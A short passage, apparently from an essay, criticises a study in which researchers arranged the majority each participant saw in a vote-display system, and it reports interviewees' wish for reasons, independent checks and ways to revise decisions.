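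More troublingly, the researchers fixed the result so that everyone lost. They chose which profiles each person saw, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw a crowd that supported it. This was a sensible way to study losing, but it means the software raised people's trust in a majority that the researchers had arranged. A government or company could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

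In follow-up interviews, people asked for reasons as well as a vote count, independent checks on the system, and a way to revise or repeal the decision. A persuasive display can't provide these protections. One interviewee said she would have to honour a result she disliked but could still protest and write letters.
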